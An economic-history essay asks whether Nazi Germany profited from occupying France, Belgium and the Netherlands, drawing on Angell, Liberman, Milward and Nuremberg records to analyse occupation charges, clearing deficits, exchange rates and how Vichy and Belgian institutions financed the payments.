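# Did Conquering Industrial Economies Pay for Nazi Germany?

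## The question and the occupation of western Europe

In May and June 1940 the German army defeated the Netherlands, Belgium and France, and for about four years afterwards Germany relied partly on what the three countries produced. German troops and agencies seized some of this output but bought most of it. French, Belgian and Dutch firms filled German orders and were paid in their own currencies, with money from their own treasuries and central banks, because Germany had made the defeated countries liable for the cost. These payments were large, but it is hard to determine whether Germany gained overall. The answer bears on an older dispute about whether anyone can profit by conquering an industrial society.

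The best-known argument that conquest does not pay predates the First World War. In *The Great Illusion*, Norman Angell (1909) argued that war had become futile, even for the winner, though people often remember him as saying it had become impossible. Wealth in an advanced economy, he held, rests on credit and commercial contracts that tie the banks and merchants of one country to those of the next. A conqueror who confiscates property undermines the credit on which its value depends, and the collapse spreads to his own country. If he leaves property with its owners to avoid the collapse, he gains nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, no individual German acquired any Alsatian property as a result. Angell knew that a victor could also demand cash, but in a chapter on the indemnity that France paid after 1871, he argued that it was worth less to Germany than it appeared.

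During the First World War, Jones (1915) made a more modest version of the argument in *The Economics of War and Conquest*. Jones thought that Angell had claimed too much. A war of conquest might well bring some economic gain, Jones wrote, but a conqueror could expect to gain considerably less than the war would cost.

The political scientist Peter Liberman took the other side in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He studied the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet dealings with eastern Europe, and concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate. He measured the result by "cumulativity", the degree to which a captured economy adds to the conqueror's strength. If Germany could draw on French output at the same rate as on its own, cumulativity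 would be 100 percent. Liberman roughly estimated it at 50 percent, which would make a resentful vassal worth about half as much as a committed ally of the same size.

Germany's conduct in western Europe does not fit neatly into Angell's argument that a conqueror must either break contracts or gain nothing. The occupation authorities left most contracts in force. A French manufacturer normally kept his factory, delivered his goods and was paid, while the French public as a whole bore the loss. This arrangement seems to have avoided the dilemma, but it may have only delayed the collapse, since a country that creates money to pay for goods it will never receive is creating economic problems for itself later.

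### What "pay" could mean

The disagreement is partly about definitions. The gross transfer is everything Germany received from an occupied country. The net gain is what remains after the costs of conquest, garrisons, administration and supplies, compared with what Germany would have had otherwise. Liberman's evidence is strongest on the gross transfer. Alex Danchev's main complaint in his review *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) was that Liberman had counted costs and benefits inside the vassal state but left out the enemies that conquest creates. Hitler's aggression ended in Germany's defeat and dismemberment, as Liberman himself acknowledged. Danchev thought this settled the matter, but it does so only if the coalition against Germany is counted against the gains from occupying France, and much of that coalition formed because of what Germany did elsewhere.

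Whether conquest paid also depends on what counts as a gain. Angell meant the prosperity of ordinary citizens, while Liberman meant the resources a state can mobilise. Both could be right about the same occupation if it supplied the army with lorries but made German households no richer. In practice the two kinds of gain are hard to separate, because goods from abroad let the government take less from its own population than it otherwise would have.

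A high yield over four years does not prove that the yield could have lasted, because four years is long enough to run down stocks, wear out machines and pile up debts that somebody else will have to deal with. Liberman thought the arrangement could have continued, writing that with a loyal and brutal German army and no Allied rescue, "occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis today". Nobody can test that, although the condition of the western economies by 1943 and 1944 is some guide.

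Whether conquest appears to have paid can depend on the comparison a writer chooses. Hein Klemann, in a chapter of *The Economics of the Second World War* (Centre for Economic Policy Research, 2020), judged that Germany had failed to exploit its empire because it drew on the conquered economies at a lower rate than on its own. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War* (2016), asked whether Germany could have managed without foreign supplies, and concluded that these had made a war on several fronts possible. The two judgements are compatible. Liberman required only half the German rate, so Germany could fall short of that rate in the conquered economies and still succeed by his standard.

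A third comparison is with what Germany could have obtained without invading. Eric Golson, writing on the neutral countries in the same CEPR volume, noted that Sweden sold Germany iron ore and ball-bearings, and that by 1945 Germany's unpaid trade balance with Switzerland had reached nearly 10.7 percent of Swiss national output. But this trade also owed something to the threat of invasion, because the neutrals gave credit partly to make themselves too useful to attack, and the fate of their neighbours no doubt helped to persuade them.

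### From defeat to liberation

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. The Dutch army surrendered within a week and the Belgian army on 28 May. The French government resigned, and a new one under Marshal Philippe Pétain signed an armistice on 22 June.

Germany governed the three countries differently. It put the Netherlands under a civilian Reich Commissioner, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart, and Belgium under a military administration led by General Alexander von Falkenhausen, which also covered two industrial departments of northern France, the Nord and the Pas-de-Calais. Dutch and Belgian ministers had gone into exile, and the senior civil servants who stayed behind ran the ministries under German supervision. France kept its own government. Germany took Alsace and the Moselle, and the armistice divided most of the rest into an Occupied Zone under direct German control and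 a Free Zone, where Pétain set up his government in the town of Vichy. Still, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) explain in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* that Vichy controlled economic policy in both zones almost from the beginning, though its laws needed German approval before they took effect in the Occupied Zone.

The Germans looted the occupied countries in the first months, encouraged by Hermann Göring, the head of Germany's Four-Year Plan. Most of the booty taken from France left in 1940, and about a third of it by value was military equipment. The occupiers then had to decide how to use the conquered economies. An occupier can seize stocks of machines, materials and workers, which is easy but ruins the place they come from, or take a share of continuing production, which does less damage but requires far more organisation. Klemann describes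 the early German approach as improvised, with army officers, Berlin officials, party ideologists and occupation authorities each following their own policies. One faction wanted to strip France of most of its industry and turn it back into a farming country, while the German Foreign Office wanted French factories to produce for the German war effort.

Organised purchasing spread nonetheless. From late 1940 to the autumn of 1941, German orders produced a boom in western Europe, and in 1941 the region reached full employment for the first time since 1929. Germany was planning for short campaigns and at first could not spend all the money France was paying it, so in May 1941 it agreed to accept less.

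The failure to defeat the Soviet Union ended this phase. In early 1942 Hitler accepted that Germany and its satellites would have to mobilise completely. Albert Speer, the new minister of munitions, set up a system to control production for Germany in French factories, while Fritz Sauckel, whom Hitler had put in charge of labour, wanted to bring French workers to Germany. The two policies conflicted because the factories needed the workers Sauckel wanted to take. German troops marched into the Free Zone in November 1942, Germany raised the occupation charge again that December, and Vichy introduced compulsory labour service in February 1943. By then coal and raw materials were running short across the occupied west.

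Allied armies landed in Normandy in June 1944. They freed Paris in August and Brussels in early September, but most of the Netherlands remained occupied through a winter of famine, and the last parts were not freed until May 1945.

### Who pays for a lorry

Suppose a French manufacturer sells Germany a lorry for 200,000 francs. On 20 May 1940, a month before the armistice, German authorities had fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the Reichsmark (RM), so the lorry costs 10,000 RM. Germany could get it in two ways, and neither required Germany to give up anything France could use.

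The first way was through occupation costs, which France had to pay, nominally for the upkeep of the German troops on its soil. Germany set them far above that upkeep, initially at 400 million francs a day. The French central bank, the Banque de France, advanced the francs to the French state and credited them to an account that the German authorities could draw on. A German army office orders the lorry and pays for it from this account. The manufacturer receives his 200,000 francs in full. The French state owes the Banque de France another 200,000 francs, and Germany owes nothing, because the money counts as France's contribution to the cost of the occupation.

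The French state must then decide what to do about its debt. It can raise taxes. It can sell bonds to savers and repay the bank, which takes the new francs out of circulation; Vichy's officials called this closing the circuit. Or it can leave the money in people's hands. Because there are now fewer goods to buy, prices then rise unless price controls and rationing hold them down. Economists call this held-back pressure on prices repressed inflation. France loses the lorry whichever option it chooses, but the choice determines which French people pay for it and when.

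The second way was clearing, a method Germany had worked out with its trading partners in the 1930s to settle trade without gold or foreign currency. Under this method, a German buyer imports the lorry and pays 10,000 RM into a clearing account in Berlin. The marks stay in Germany, and the French authorities pay the manufacturer 200,000 francs. If trade is in balance, those francs come from a French importer who has bought, say, 10,000 RM worth of German coal, and the marks in Berlin go to the German mine, so the lorry has in effect been swapped for the coal.

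But Germany sent much less than it took. With no coal importer to supply the francs, the French treasury or central bank had to provide them, and France was left with a 10,000 RM claim in a clearing account that it could not turn into goods. The sum of such claims is the clearing deficit. Before the war, countries trading with Germany had some choice about whether to build up these claims. Romania's central bank would not buy an exporter's marks until a Romanian importer asked for them, so the exporter had to wait. According to Scherner and White, paying exporters immediately and in full became standard practice in France, Belgium and, until 1941, the Netherlands. On paper, clearing was the gentler method because it left Germany with a debt. In December 1943, Pierre Cathala, Vichy's finance minister, was still claiming that Germany would one day repay it.

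Pierre Arnoult, a French inspector of finances, wrote of both methods after the war that the Germans had always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us".

The exchange rate added to Germany's advantage. The historian Alan Milward, whose figures Occhino and colleagues rely on, estimated from dollar rates in June 1940 that the rate of 20 francs to the mark overvalued the mark by 50 percent. If that means a fair rate was about 13.3 francs, the lorry should have cost 15,000 RM through clearing. The effect on the occupation account was just as large, because Germany fixed its demand in marks. Its 20 million RM a day bought 2,000 such lorries at the imposed rate and would have bought about 1,333 at the fair rate.

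Displaced orders were German military and civilian contracts placed with firms in occupied countries. The term describes where the work was done, not how it was funded. If the German army lacked capacity at home and ordered a hundred lorries from a French firm, that was a displaced order, but the money might still come from the occupation account or through clearing. Adding the value of displaced orders to the occupation costs and the clearing deficit can therefore count the same goods twice.

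### The evidence

The financial accounts are the fullest source. Ledgers and official reports record what each treasury and central bank paid, often year by year. They are a less reliable guide to the goods Germany took. In 1941 the German account in Paris held large unspent balances, so France had paid for goods that Germany had not yet taken. Property seized without compensation does not appear among the payments. A franc also bought a very different amount in 1944 than in 1940.

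Historians measure the burden of these payments by comparing them with national income, which is itself an estimate for these years. Official statistics missed the black market. Scherner and White cite research that puts clandestine production in the Netherlands at about 20 to 25 percent of farm output. Where hidden output was that large, comparing payments with official national income overstates the burden.

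Procurement and labour records measure the physical goods and the people more directly. Jonas Scherner showed that deliveries of weapons and other goods from occupied Europe were far larger, and continued for longer, than earlier scholars had believed. But the records are incomplete. Nobody knows how much Germany spent on its huge construction projects in the occupied countries, and for decades after the war people in the liberated countries preferred not to discuss economic collaboration. The good profits that Danish firms had earned under the occupation, for example, were hushed up.

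None of these records can show what would have happened without the payments, so Occhino and colleagues built a mathematical model of the French economy and compared its path under different policies. Because the model unrealistically assumes identical households with perfect foresight, its results are best read as estimates of the effects' approximate size.

Western Europe yielded far more per head than Poland or the occupied Soviet Union, as one would expect if industrial societies are easier to exploit. But the west also saw little fighting between June 1940 and the summer of 1944, and the Nazis, following their racial doctrine, treated its non-Jewish population far better than they treated Slavs, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison alone how much of the difference was due to industry.

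## What the financial accounts show for France

German troops arrived in France in May 1940 with money printed for the invasion. On 3 May Germany had created the Reichskreditkassen, military credit offices whose notes soldiers could spend in the countries they entered. Nobody could spend the notes in Germany or exchange them for Reichsmarks, so any inflation they caused would stay in France. Occhino and colleagues explain that the Banque de France had to exchange the notes for francs and charged the French state for them as an occupation cost. The state therefore bore the loss instead of the people who accepted the notes from soldiers.

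The notes also gave Germany leverage in the talks over occupation costs, because it could print as many as it liked until France agreed to pay in some other way. Charles Gerthoffer, a French prosecutor, made this point in January 1946 at the International Military Tribunal, the Nuremberg trial of leading Nazis. He told the court that Germany had refused to withdraw the notes on 14 August 1940, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946). A wartime account of German military currency on the website Lone Sentry says that the Germans usually stopped issuing notes once they had come to terms with a country's central bank, and then paid their troops in local money from occupation payments.

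On 25 August 1940, the Banque de France agreed to lend the French state up to 85 billion francs for the occupation. With each advance, the Reichskreditkassen received an equal deposit at the bank. German offices spent these deposits on French goods, while the loan stayed on the books until the state repaid it. At 400 million francs a day, 85 billion would last 212 days, and the limit had to be raised repeatedly. The arrangement had a precedent in September 1938, when the bank promised to advance the government up to 25 billion francs for French defence if war broke out.

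### The daily charge

The armistice obliged France to maintain the occupation troops but named no sum. At first General Mieth, speaking for Germany, agreed with the French negotiators that France should not have to support troops who were there to fight Britain, but by 16 July he was refusing to discuss the matter. On 8 August Hans Hemmen, the head of the German economic delegation, demanded at least 20 million RM (400 million francs) a day, with the cost of billeting the troops to be paid separately.

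The French replied that no ordinary occupation force could cost so much. A French economic institute later calculated that Germany could have justified at most 74.5 billion francs for the whole occupation, a sum France paid in about six months at the initial rate. General Charles Huntziger, head of the French delegation, warned that Germany could buy up all of France with this money. Hemmen conceded that the charge was heavy and reminded the French of the reparations they had imposed on Germany at Versailles. France accepted the charge under protest on 26 August. In internal messages, the German command claimed the right to interpret "maintenance" as broadly as possible and set aside for the Four-Year Plan any francs its troops did not need.

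In 1940, German offices spent less than two-fifths of what France paid into the occupation account. In May 1941, according to Gerthoffer, the French suspended payments, then resumed them under German pressure at a lower rate of 300 million francs (15 million RM) a day. Occhino and colleagues attribute the reduction to the unspent money, French protests, and a French offer of shares in Polish and Balkan companies that Germany wanted. Germany paid for some of these foreign holdings, including the Bor copper mines in Yugoslavia, out of the occupation account, so France in effect funded the purchases itself. In another transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project, Hemmen tells the French that whatever they received for their shares would come from the occupation costs.

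After the German advance in the Soviet Union stalled, the surplus soon disappeared. On 15 December 1942, a month after occupying the Free Zone, Germany raised the charge to 500 million francs (25 million RM) a day. A week earlier, the Reichsbank's economists had reported on whether France could bear the increase. They concluded that France had already been paying relatively more than Germany had paid after the First World War, according to a speech by Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, reproduced in PHDN (1945).

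The increase was smaller in real terms than in francs. Official French prices rose by 17 to 24 percent a year during the occupation, so 500 million francs in December 1942 bought roughly what 300 to 350 million had bought in August 1940. Measured in goods at official prices, the first of the three charges was the heaviest, although Germany could not yet spend it.

### What France paid, year by year

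Occhino and colleagues take their annual figures for French payments from Alan Milward. In one place they call these figures occupation costs, meaning the sums actually transferred to the German authorities. In another they call them occupation charges "including bilateral trade credits", which would mean that the total already includes the clearing deficit. The two definitions differ by well over 100 billion francs.

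Hemmen's final report, completed in December 1944 and quoted by Gerthoffer at Nuremberg, can settle the question because it gives both what France paid into the occupation account and what Germany spent from it. The table below converts his figures from marks at 20 francs to the mark, and its last column shows what is left of Milward's figure after subtracting the payments into the account.

| Year | Milward's series (billion francs) | Paid into the occupation account | Spent from it by Germany | Milward's series minus payments into the account |
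|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 31.4 | 1.6 |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 121.5 | 104.1 | 22.8 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 109.5 | 165.4 | 47.2 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 194.0 | 190.5 | 79.6 |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 126.9 | 135.0 | 79.4 |
| Total | 862.5 | 631.9 | 626.3 | 230.6 |

Hemmen's payment figures match the daily charge. His 1942 figure is exactly 365 days at 15 million RM, and his 1941 figure is exactly what France would have owed if the rate had dropped from 20 million to 15 million RM on 1 May. Milward's series must therefore include amounts beyond the daily charge, and by 1943 these came to almost 80 billion francs a year.

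Billeting and clearing account for nearly all of the total in the last column. Hemmen put occupation costs and billeting together at 34 billion RM, or 680 billion francs, which leaves about 48 billion francs for billeting after occupation costs are subtracted. Gerthoffer put Germany's clearing debt at the liberation at 170.6 billion francs. Together, billeting and clearing come to about 219 billion, within 12 billion of that total. Hemmen's rounding could explain most of the gap, and the separate charge of 1 billion francs a month for the small Italian occupation zone may explain some of the rest.

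The Reichsbank study also shows that Milward's series includes clearing. In early December 1942 the bank's economists estimated the burden on France since the armistice at 18.5 billion RM, or 370 billion francs. Milward's series reaches 382.6 billion francs at the end of that month, while payments into the occupation account had reached only 311 billion. The series' total of 862.5 billion francs is therefore close to a full count of what France paid in money. The smaller figure of 631.9 billion, which the prosecution used at Nuremberg, covers only the occupation account.

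At the end of 1943 Germany owed France 118.8 billion francs on the clearing account. Milward's series already includes this debt, so it should be added only to totals based on the occupation account. Norway and Italy also owed France much smaller amounts, while France owed 7.6 billion francs to six other countries, including Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

The German debt then grew by about 52 billion francs in roughly the last eight months before the liberation. By then France had transferred 221.1 billion francs to Germany through clearing, and Germany had transferred 50.5 billion to France, less than a quarter as much. Occhino and colleagues call clearing modest compared with the occupation costs, which is fair for the occupation as a whole because clearing made up about a fifth of the total, but its share was rising.

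According to Hemmen's figures, Germany had about 66 billion francs unspent at the end of 1941. In 1942 it spent 56 billion francs more than France paid in, and by the end of the occupation it had used 99 percent of the money. The common observation that France paid more than Germany could spend is therefore true of the first 18 months but misleading about the occupation as a whole. Milward's series is also a poor guide to when the goods left French hands, because spending from the occupation account rose by more than half between 1941 and 1942 while payments into it fell.

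The total also mixes francs of very different value. Correcting for official retail prices, Occhino and colleagues put the real total at 479 billion francs, slightly more than France's national output in 1939. The official index probably understates inflation, so the real value was probably somewhat lower. Some accounts mistakenly quote the 479 billion as the number of francs that changed hands.

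### Twenty francs to the mark

German authorities first set the rate of 20 francs for the occupation notes and later extended it to the Reichsmark. How much Germany gained depends on what the rate should have been, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The table applies several of these estimates to the earlier example of a 200,000-franc lorry, which cost a German buyer 10,000 RM at the imposed rate.

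| Basis of the fair rate | Francs to the mark | Fair price of the lorry (RM) | German saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on the Berlin exchange, as cited at Nuremberg | 17.65 | 11,300 | 12% |
| Dollar rates, June 1940 (Milward, 50% overvalued) | 13.3 | 15,000 | 33% |
| Pound rates, 1939 (Milward, 54 to 63% overvalued) | 12.3 to 13.0 | 15,400 to 16,300 | 35 to 39% |
| Purchasing power, as cited at Nuremberg | 10 | 20,000 | 50% |

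Milward's estimates are the best supported. The Berlin rate came from a market the German government controlled, and the purchasing-power figure came from a prosecutor trying to prove plunder. By Milward's figures, Germany bought French goods at a discount of a third to two-fifths.

The French seller received his full price and the franc accounts record it, so this discount should not be added to the 862.5 billion francs. It does lower the totals in marks. The 631.9 billion francs paid into the occupation account appear in German records as 31.6 billion RM, but at 13.3 francs to the mark they would be worth about 47 billion RM. Studies that rely on the German figure therefore undervalue what France handed over, at least for the early years.

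Inflation then gradually removed this advantage. Hemmen reported that the cost of living rose by 166 percent in France between autumn 1940 and February 1944, but by only 7 percent in Germany. If 13.3 francs was a fair rate in 1940, the fair rate by early 1944 was about 33, and a German who bought at French market prices got a bad bargain at 20. With French prices rising by about a fifth each year, a 50 percent overvaluation would have disappeared by late 1942, shortly before Germany raised the daily charge. The reversal probably came later and was less complete, because official German prices are an unreliable measure: controls held them down while goods vanished from the shops. Germany could also buy at controlled French prices when it did not need the black market.

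The exchange rate also encouraged the French to cooperate. Because the franc was cheap, French firms could sell to Germany more profitably than at home. Vichy wanted to recover some of these profits with a heavy tax on exports, but Germany objected, and the tax ended up low.

### How Vichy found the money

France had no access to foreign lenders, so the money had to come from taxes, bonds sold at home or the Banque de France, which could create it. Occhino and colleagues calculated what share of total state spending each source covered, though their percentages do not add up to exactly 100 in any year.

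| Year | Ordinary spending (billion francs) | Payments to Germany | Taxes | Bonds | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 203.6 | 81.6 | 25.2% | 27.2% | 43.6% |
| 1941 | 120.8 | 144.3 | 30.3% | 34.6% | 34.4% |
| 1942 | 133.2 | 156.7 | 35.6% | 26.1% | 40.4% |
| 1943 | 135.3 | 273.6 | 29.8% | 34.7% | 37.6% |
| 1944 | 212.8 | 206.3 | 29.5% | 52.6% | 14.9% |

Over the whole occupation, taxes covered about 30 percent of spending, bonds 36 percent and new money 34 percent. Taxes fell short of ordinary government spending every year and came close only in 1943, when they covered nine-tenths of it, so in practice France paid Germany entirely with borrowed and newly created money. The yearly figures are from Occhino and colleagues, who nonetheless say that taxes roughly covered ordinary spending.

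Vichy did try to collect more tax. In 1942 it ended exemptions for farmers and raised indirect taxes. Revenue from the tax on farm profits rose from about 30 million francs to over a billion in a single year. Wages were now taxed at 16 percent and business profits at 21 percent. Because the economy was shrinking, these measures only kept total revenue steady in real terms, at 55 to 59 billion francs in 1938 prices. As a share of official output, it rose from 14 percent before the war to 25 percent in 1943.

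Everything else depended on the *politique de circuit*, the policy of selling bonds to the public and using the proceeds to repay the Banque de France. This worked only as long as people were willing to hold bonds and did not rush to spend their cash on goods.

The government therefore made it difficult to do anything else with money. Rationing left people with less to buy. A law of June 1941 required banks to put their "surplus funds" into short-term government bonds. These bonds rose from a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 to 90 percent by the end of 1943. According to Yves Bouthillier, finance minister until 1942, the main banks had come to see themselves as agencies of the Treasury. Other laws required people to make any payment above 3,000 francs by cheque, which kept large sums inside the banking system and made them harder to hide from the tax authorities.

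Buying shares was an obvious way to protect wealth, because shares might keep their value when money did not. The German authorities had closed the stock exchange and feared that it would become a barometer of political opinion. French officials persuaded them to reopen it in October 1940 by arguing that France could hardly pay the occupation charges without a market for bonds. For five months investors in Paris could trade only bonds. When share trading resumed in March 1941, Vichy capped dividends and soon allowed a share price to rise by no more than 1 percent a day, though it could fall by 3 percent. Prices kept climbing. To bring them down, the German authorities sold securities that had belonged to Jews and threatened to close the exchange again.

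Controls on wages and prices supported the rest of the scheme. The republican government had frozen wages in November 1939, and Vichy kept the freeze but allowed average rises of 12 percent for men and 20 percent for women in May 1941. By one contemporary estimate, wages had risen 60 percent by 1944 and official prices 150 percent, so even at official prices a worker's pay bought about a third less than before the war. Most people also used the black market, which ran on cash and so kept money out of the banks. The Germans also undermined the controls by paying French workers more than French employers were allowed to.

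Much money thus escaped the circuit, but the system kept working until the liberation. It nearly failed twice. In September 1942 the growth of bank deposits slowed abruptly. In the autumn of 1943, after the Allies bombed Nantes, deposits fell while the black markets in gold and foreign currency boomed, and the Banque de France had to buy securities to prevent a panic. This stability came at savers' expense. Government bonds yielded about 3 percent while official prices rose by 17 to 24 percent a year, so a bondholder lost between 12 and 17 percent of his purchasing power annually. The central government's debt tripled, from 423 billion francs in 1939 to 1,334 billion by the end of the war.

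### Why the ministers defended the franc

Germany fixed its demand in marks at an unchanging exchange rate, so every rise in French prices reduced what the daily payment could buy. Vichy's ministers could have frustrated Germany by letting inflation run, but they considered this and rejected it.

When Pierre Cathala became finance minister in April 1942, he considered what inflation would do. He reasoned that it might have stimulated production in a depressed economy, but the war ruled that out, so it would only ruin bondholders and discredit the state. He called defending the franc a national duty. Officials remembered the inflation of the 1920s, and the regime did not want to alienate conservative savers who lived on interest from bonds. Vichy's concern for property also extended to taxes. It cut the inheritance tax in November 1940, when it was already paying Germany 400 million francs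 a day.

Bouthillier also reasoned that an accommodating French government would be less of a burden than direct German rule, and that a France with a sound currency would earn a place in the economic order Germany was building. Yves Bréart de Boisanger, governor of the Banque de France, admitted that on purely financial grounds he would soon have demanded that the government suspend payments. He did not, because he believed that France and Germany had to be reconciled.

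There is a case, then, that Vichy gave more than it had to. Wilson Quarterly's *France Under Nazi Rule* (2008) made that case strongly, reporting that France had "voluntarily" handed over far more money and manpower than the armistice required because its leaders expected Britain to surrender and wanted Hitler's favour. The article it was summarising, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White's *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), had a rather different emphasis, describing charges that Germany imposed and French policies that managed them.

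The armistice named no sum for occupation costs, so it is hard to say what it required, and France contested the daily charge for weeks. When French negotiators resisted the clearing agreement in October 1940, the German negotiator Hemmen threatened to seize France's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. The deposits were in the Free Zone, so this was a threat to occupy the zone. Vichy had more choice over how it raised the money and how hard it worked to protect the franc's value, and its choices helped Germany a great deal. A collapsing franc would have made French goods harder for Germany to buy.

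The charge fell by a quarter after the suspension of May 1941, which suggests that the French sometimes had more room to refuse than they used. But Germany then had tens of billions of francs it had no use for yet, so the reduction cost it little. By December 1942 it needed the money and had troops throughout the country. If Vichy had let the franc collapse then, Germany could have raised the charge again or gone back to seizing goods.

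### What the accounts leave out

These figures exclude what Germany took without paying. Milward estimated this booty at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices for 1940 to 1944, including 52.4 billion of military equipment. The closest comparable figure for France's payments is 479 billion francs, after correction for inflation. The booty adds nearly a third to that total, or about a fifth if military equipment is excluded as ordinary spoils of war.

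The Nuremberg indictment gives larger sums. An extract on PHDN puts plunder from private enterprise at 257 billion francs and from the French state at 55 billion, both separate from the Treasury's payments. These sums probably overlap heavily with Milward's figure for booty and appear to be in wartime francs, so adding them to his figure would be a mistake.

According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, Gerthoffer valued the transport equipment that Germany took, including most of the French locomotives and rolling stock in good condition, at about 188 billion francs. That transcript contains many slips in its numbers. He put manufactured goods at about 185 billion, but could not say how much of that Germany had settled through the occupation account or clearing. Machinery removed from French factories came to more than 9 billion. In December 1941 the Germans imposed a levy of 1 billion francs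 on French Jews, and as they retreated in 1944 they took more than 6.8 billion francs from branches of the Banque de France. In Alsace and the Moselle, which they treated as part of Germany, they paid in marks for some products but took about 27 billion francs' worth of coal, iron, potash, machinery and other goods without paying.

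## What the financial accounts show for Belgium and the Netherlands

When German troops reached Brussels in May 1940, the city had no working central bank. The National Bank of Belgium had left for France with the government, taking its staff and banknotes. It had already deposited its gold, worth about 24 billion Belgian francs, with banks in Britain, the United States and France. The private bankers who stayed behind worried about how the state would pay salaries and pensions. They also feared that the German army would flood the country with Reichskreditkassen notes, the occupation money it was spending in France, so they agreed to help found a new bank to issue currency.

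### A bank of issue that issued no notes

*A Small Nation in the Turmoil of the Second World War* (Van der Wee and Verbreyt, 2009) describes the negotiations. The first German plan, in June 1940, resembled the bank that Germany had set up in occupied Poland. The plan gave almost all the power to a chairman, backed the new notes with a general mortgage on Belgian real estate, and barred the bank from lending against government debt. The bankers fought hardest against the lending ban, because the Belgian state relied on borrowing and would soon have to pay for the occupation. Germany dropped both the ban and the mortgage. But it insisted that Reichsmarks and claims on German institutions count as backing for the currency, so the bank could create francs against marks it had no power to spend.

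When the bank opened on 13 July 1940, the original reason for it had almost disappeared, because Georges Janssen, the governor of the National Bank, had returned to Brussels a few days earlier and the National Bank's notes were on their way back. Janssen soon headed both banks, which shared a building and staff. The National Bank kept supplying the country's notes and the new bank never issued any, so Verhoeyen's *De Emissiebank* calls it a bank of issue in name only.

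Belgian law made it a crime to give the enemy financial help, and in August 1940 Janssen persuaded the Germans to move the clearing with Germany from the National Bank to the new bank. Verhoeyen thinks Janssen and the private bankers wanted a separate institution to do the dirty work of the occupation. Van der Wee and Verbreyt are more charitable, writing that Janssen knew the National Bank might one day have to justify what it had done. In practice, the new bank paid Germany's suppliers with notes that the National Bank advanced to it.

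The Banque de France handed the Belgian gold it held to the Reichsbank, the German central bank, which informed Brussels in October 1942 that the German government had requisitioned it. When the Belgians refused to name an account for payment, Germany deposited 552 million RM with a court in Berlin. France later gave Belgium about 198 tonnes of gold as a replacement and recovered roughly 64 percent of that amount from an Allied pool of looted gold. The Belgian figures below exclude the loss because France ultimately bore it.

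### The monthly charge

On 26 July 1940 the German military administration demanded 3 billion francs as an advance on occupation costs that nobody had yet calculated. Oscar Plisnier, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Finance, consulted three lawyers, who advised him that under the Hague Convention, the treaty on the laws of war, Belgium owed only the upkeep of the troops occupying it, not of the army assembling on the coast to invade Britain. Eggert Reeder, who ran the administration under Falkenhausen, listened to the argument but still wanted the money by 20 August, and Plisnier paid. In November Reeder demanded another 2.5 billion for the last two months of the year.

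Plisnier and Janssen protested, with some success, that no Belgian budget could bear such sums. They had expected a regular charge of about 1.25 billion francs a month, but in January 1941 Germany set it at 1 billion, starting in February. After the invasion of the Soviet Union, many German troops left Belgium and Plisnier hoped for a further cut, but Germany raised the charge to 1.5 billion. In November 1941 the Germans offered to settle for 1.25 billion if the National Bank would lend them the other 250 million every month. Albert Goffin, who had become governor when Janssen died, refused because such a loan would be a crime under Belgian law. The charge therefore stayed at 1.5 billion francs a month, or 120 million RM, until the liberation.

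### How the clearing debt overtook the charge

The charge had a limit, but the clearing rules that Germany announced on 10 July 1940 did not limit Belgium's exports to Germany or oblige Germany to send anything in return. The bank of issue had to pay Belgian exporters at once and could check their invoices only afterwards. If it refused, a German commissioner could order it to pay.

The rules also fixed the mark at 12.50 Belgian francs, up from 10 francs on 10 May, according to Verhoeyen. A Belgian lorry priced at 125,000 francs now cost a German buyer 10,000 RM instead of 12,500, a fifth less.

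Janssen believed at first that he could turn clearing to Belgium's advantage. He thought Belgium could export goods to build up a credit in Berlin, then spend it on German grain and raw materials. In August 1940 he signed a separate agreement with the Reichsbank that he hoped would keep the account in balance. But German buyers paid into a different office, over which the Reichsbank had no authority, and Germany allowed hardly any exports to Belgium. On 23 July 1940, less than two weeks after the system began, a Deutsche Bank official named Bergmann had written to his superiors that the account would certainly not balance. He predicted that the Belgian bank would have to advance the money without limit, as banks in Norway and Denmark were already doing.

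The bankers would not carry this risk themselves. Plisnier gave them a state guarantee of 1 billion francs in 1940, raised it to 1.5 billion that November, and removed the limit a year later. From then on, Belgian taxpayers would have to cover any debt Germany failed to pay.

The debt was still modest in the summer of 1941, and much of it came from Belgian companies selling shares in foreign firms to German buyers. Germany then began using clearing to get around the limit on occupation costs. In August its officials announced that the occupation account had been paying for goods meant for the army in general, especially the eastern front, and that these belonged in the clearing because they were not costs of occupying Belgium. The Belgian lawyers had drawn the same distinction, but Germany did not refund the money. It credited 105 million RM to the bank of issue in Berlin and demanded 1.3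 billion new francs for its own account in Brussels. Plisnier objected that Belgium would be paying twice, once as occupation costs and again through clearing. In December the German commissioner ordered the bank to pay another 540 million francs for army purchases and Belgian labour used in France, although the directors argued that France should bear that cost.

The table's figures for the growth of Germany's own debt are calculated from the year-end clearing balances in Van der Wee and Verbreyt. The occupation costs are the monthly charge multiplied by the number of months it applied. Both sets of figures are converted at 12.50 francs to the mark.

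| Year | Occupation charge (billion francs) | Occupation charge (billion RM) | Growth of German clearing debt (billion francs) | Growth of German clearing debt (billion RM) | Both channels (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 6.2 |
| 1941 | 12.0 | 0.96 | 6.3 | 0.50 | 18.3 |
| 1942 | 18.0 | 1.44 | 15.2 | 1.22 | 33.2 |
| 1943 | 18.0 | 1.44 | 21.8 | 1.75 | 39.8 |
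| 1944 | 12.0 | 0.96 | 13.4 | 1.07 | 25.4 |
| Total | 65.5 | 5.24 | 57.4 | 4.59 | 122.9 |

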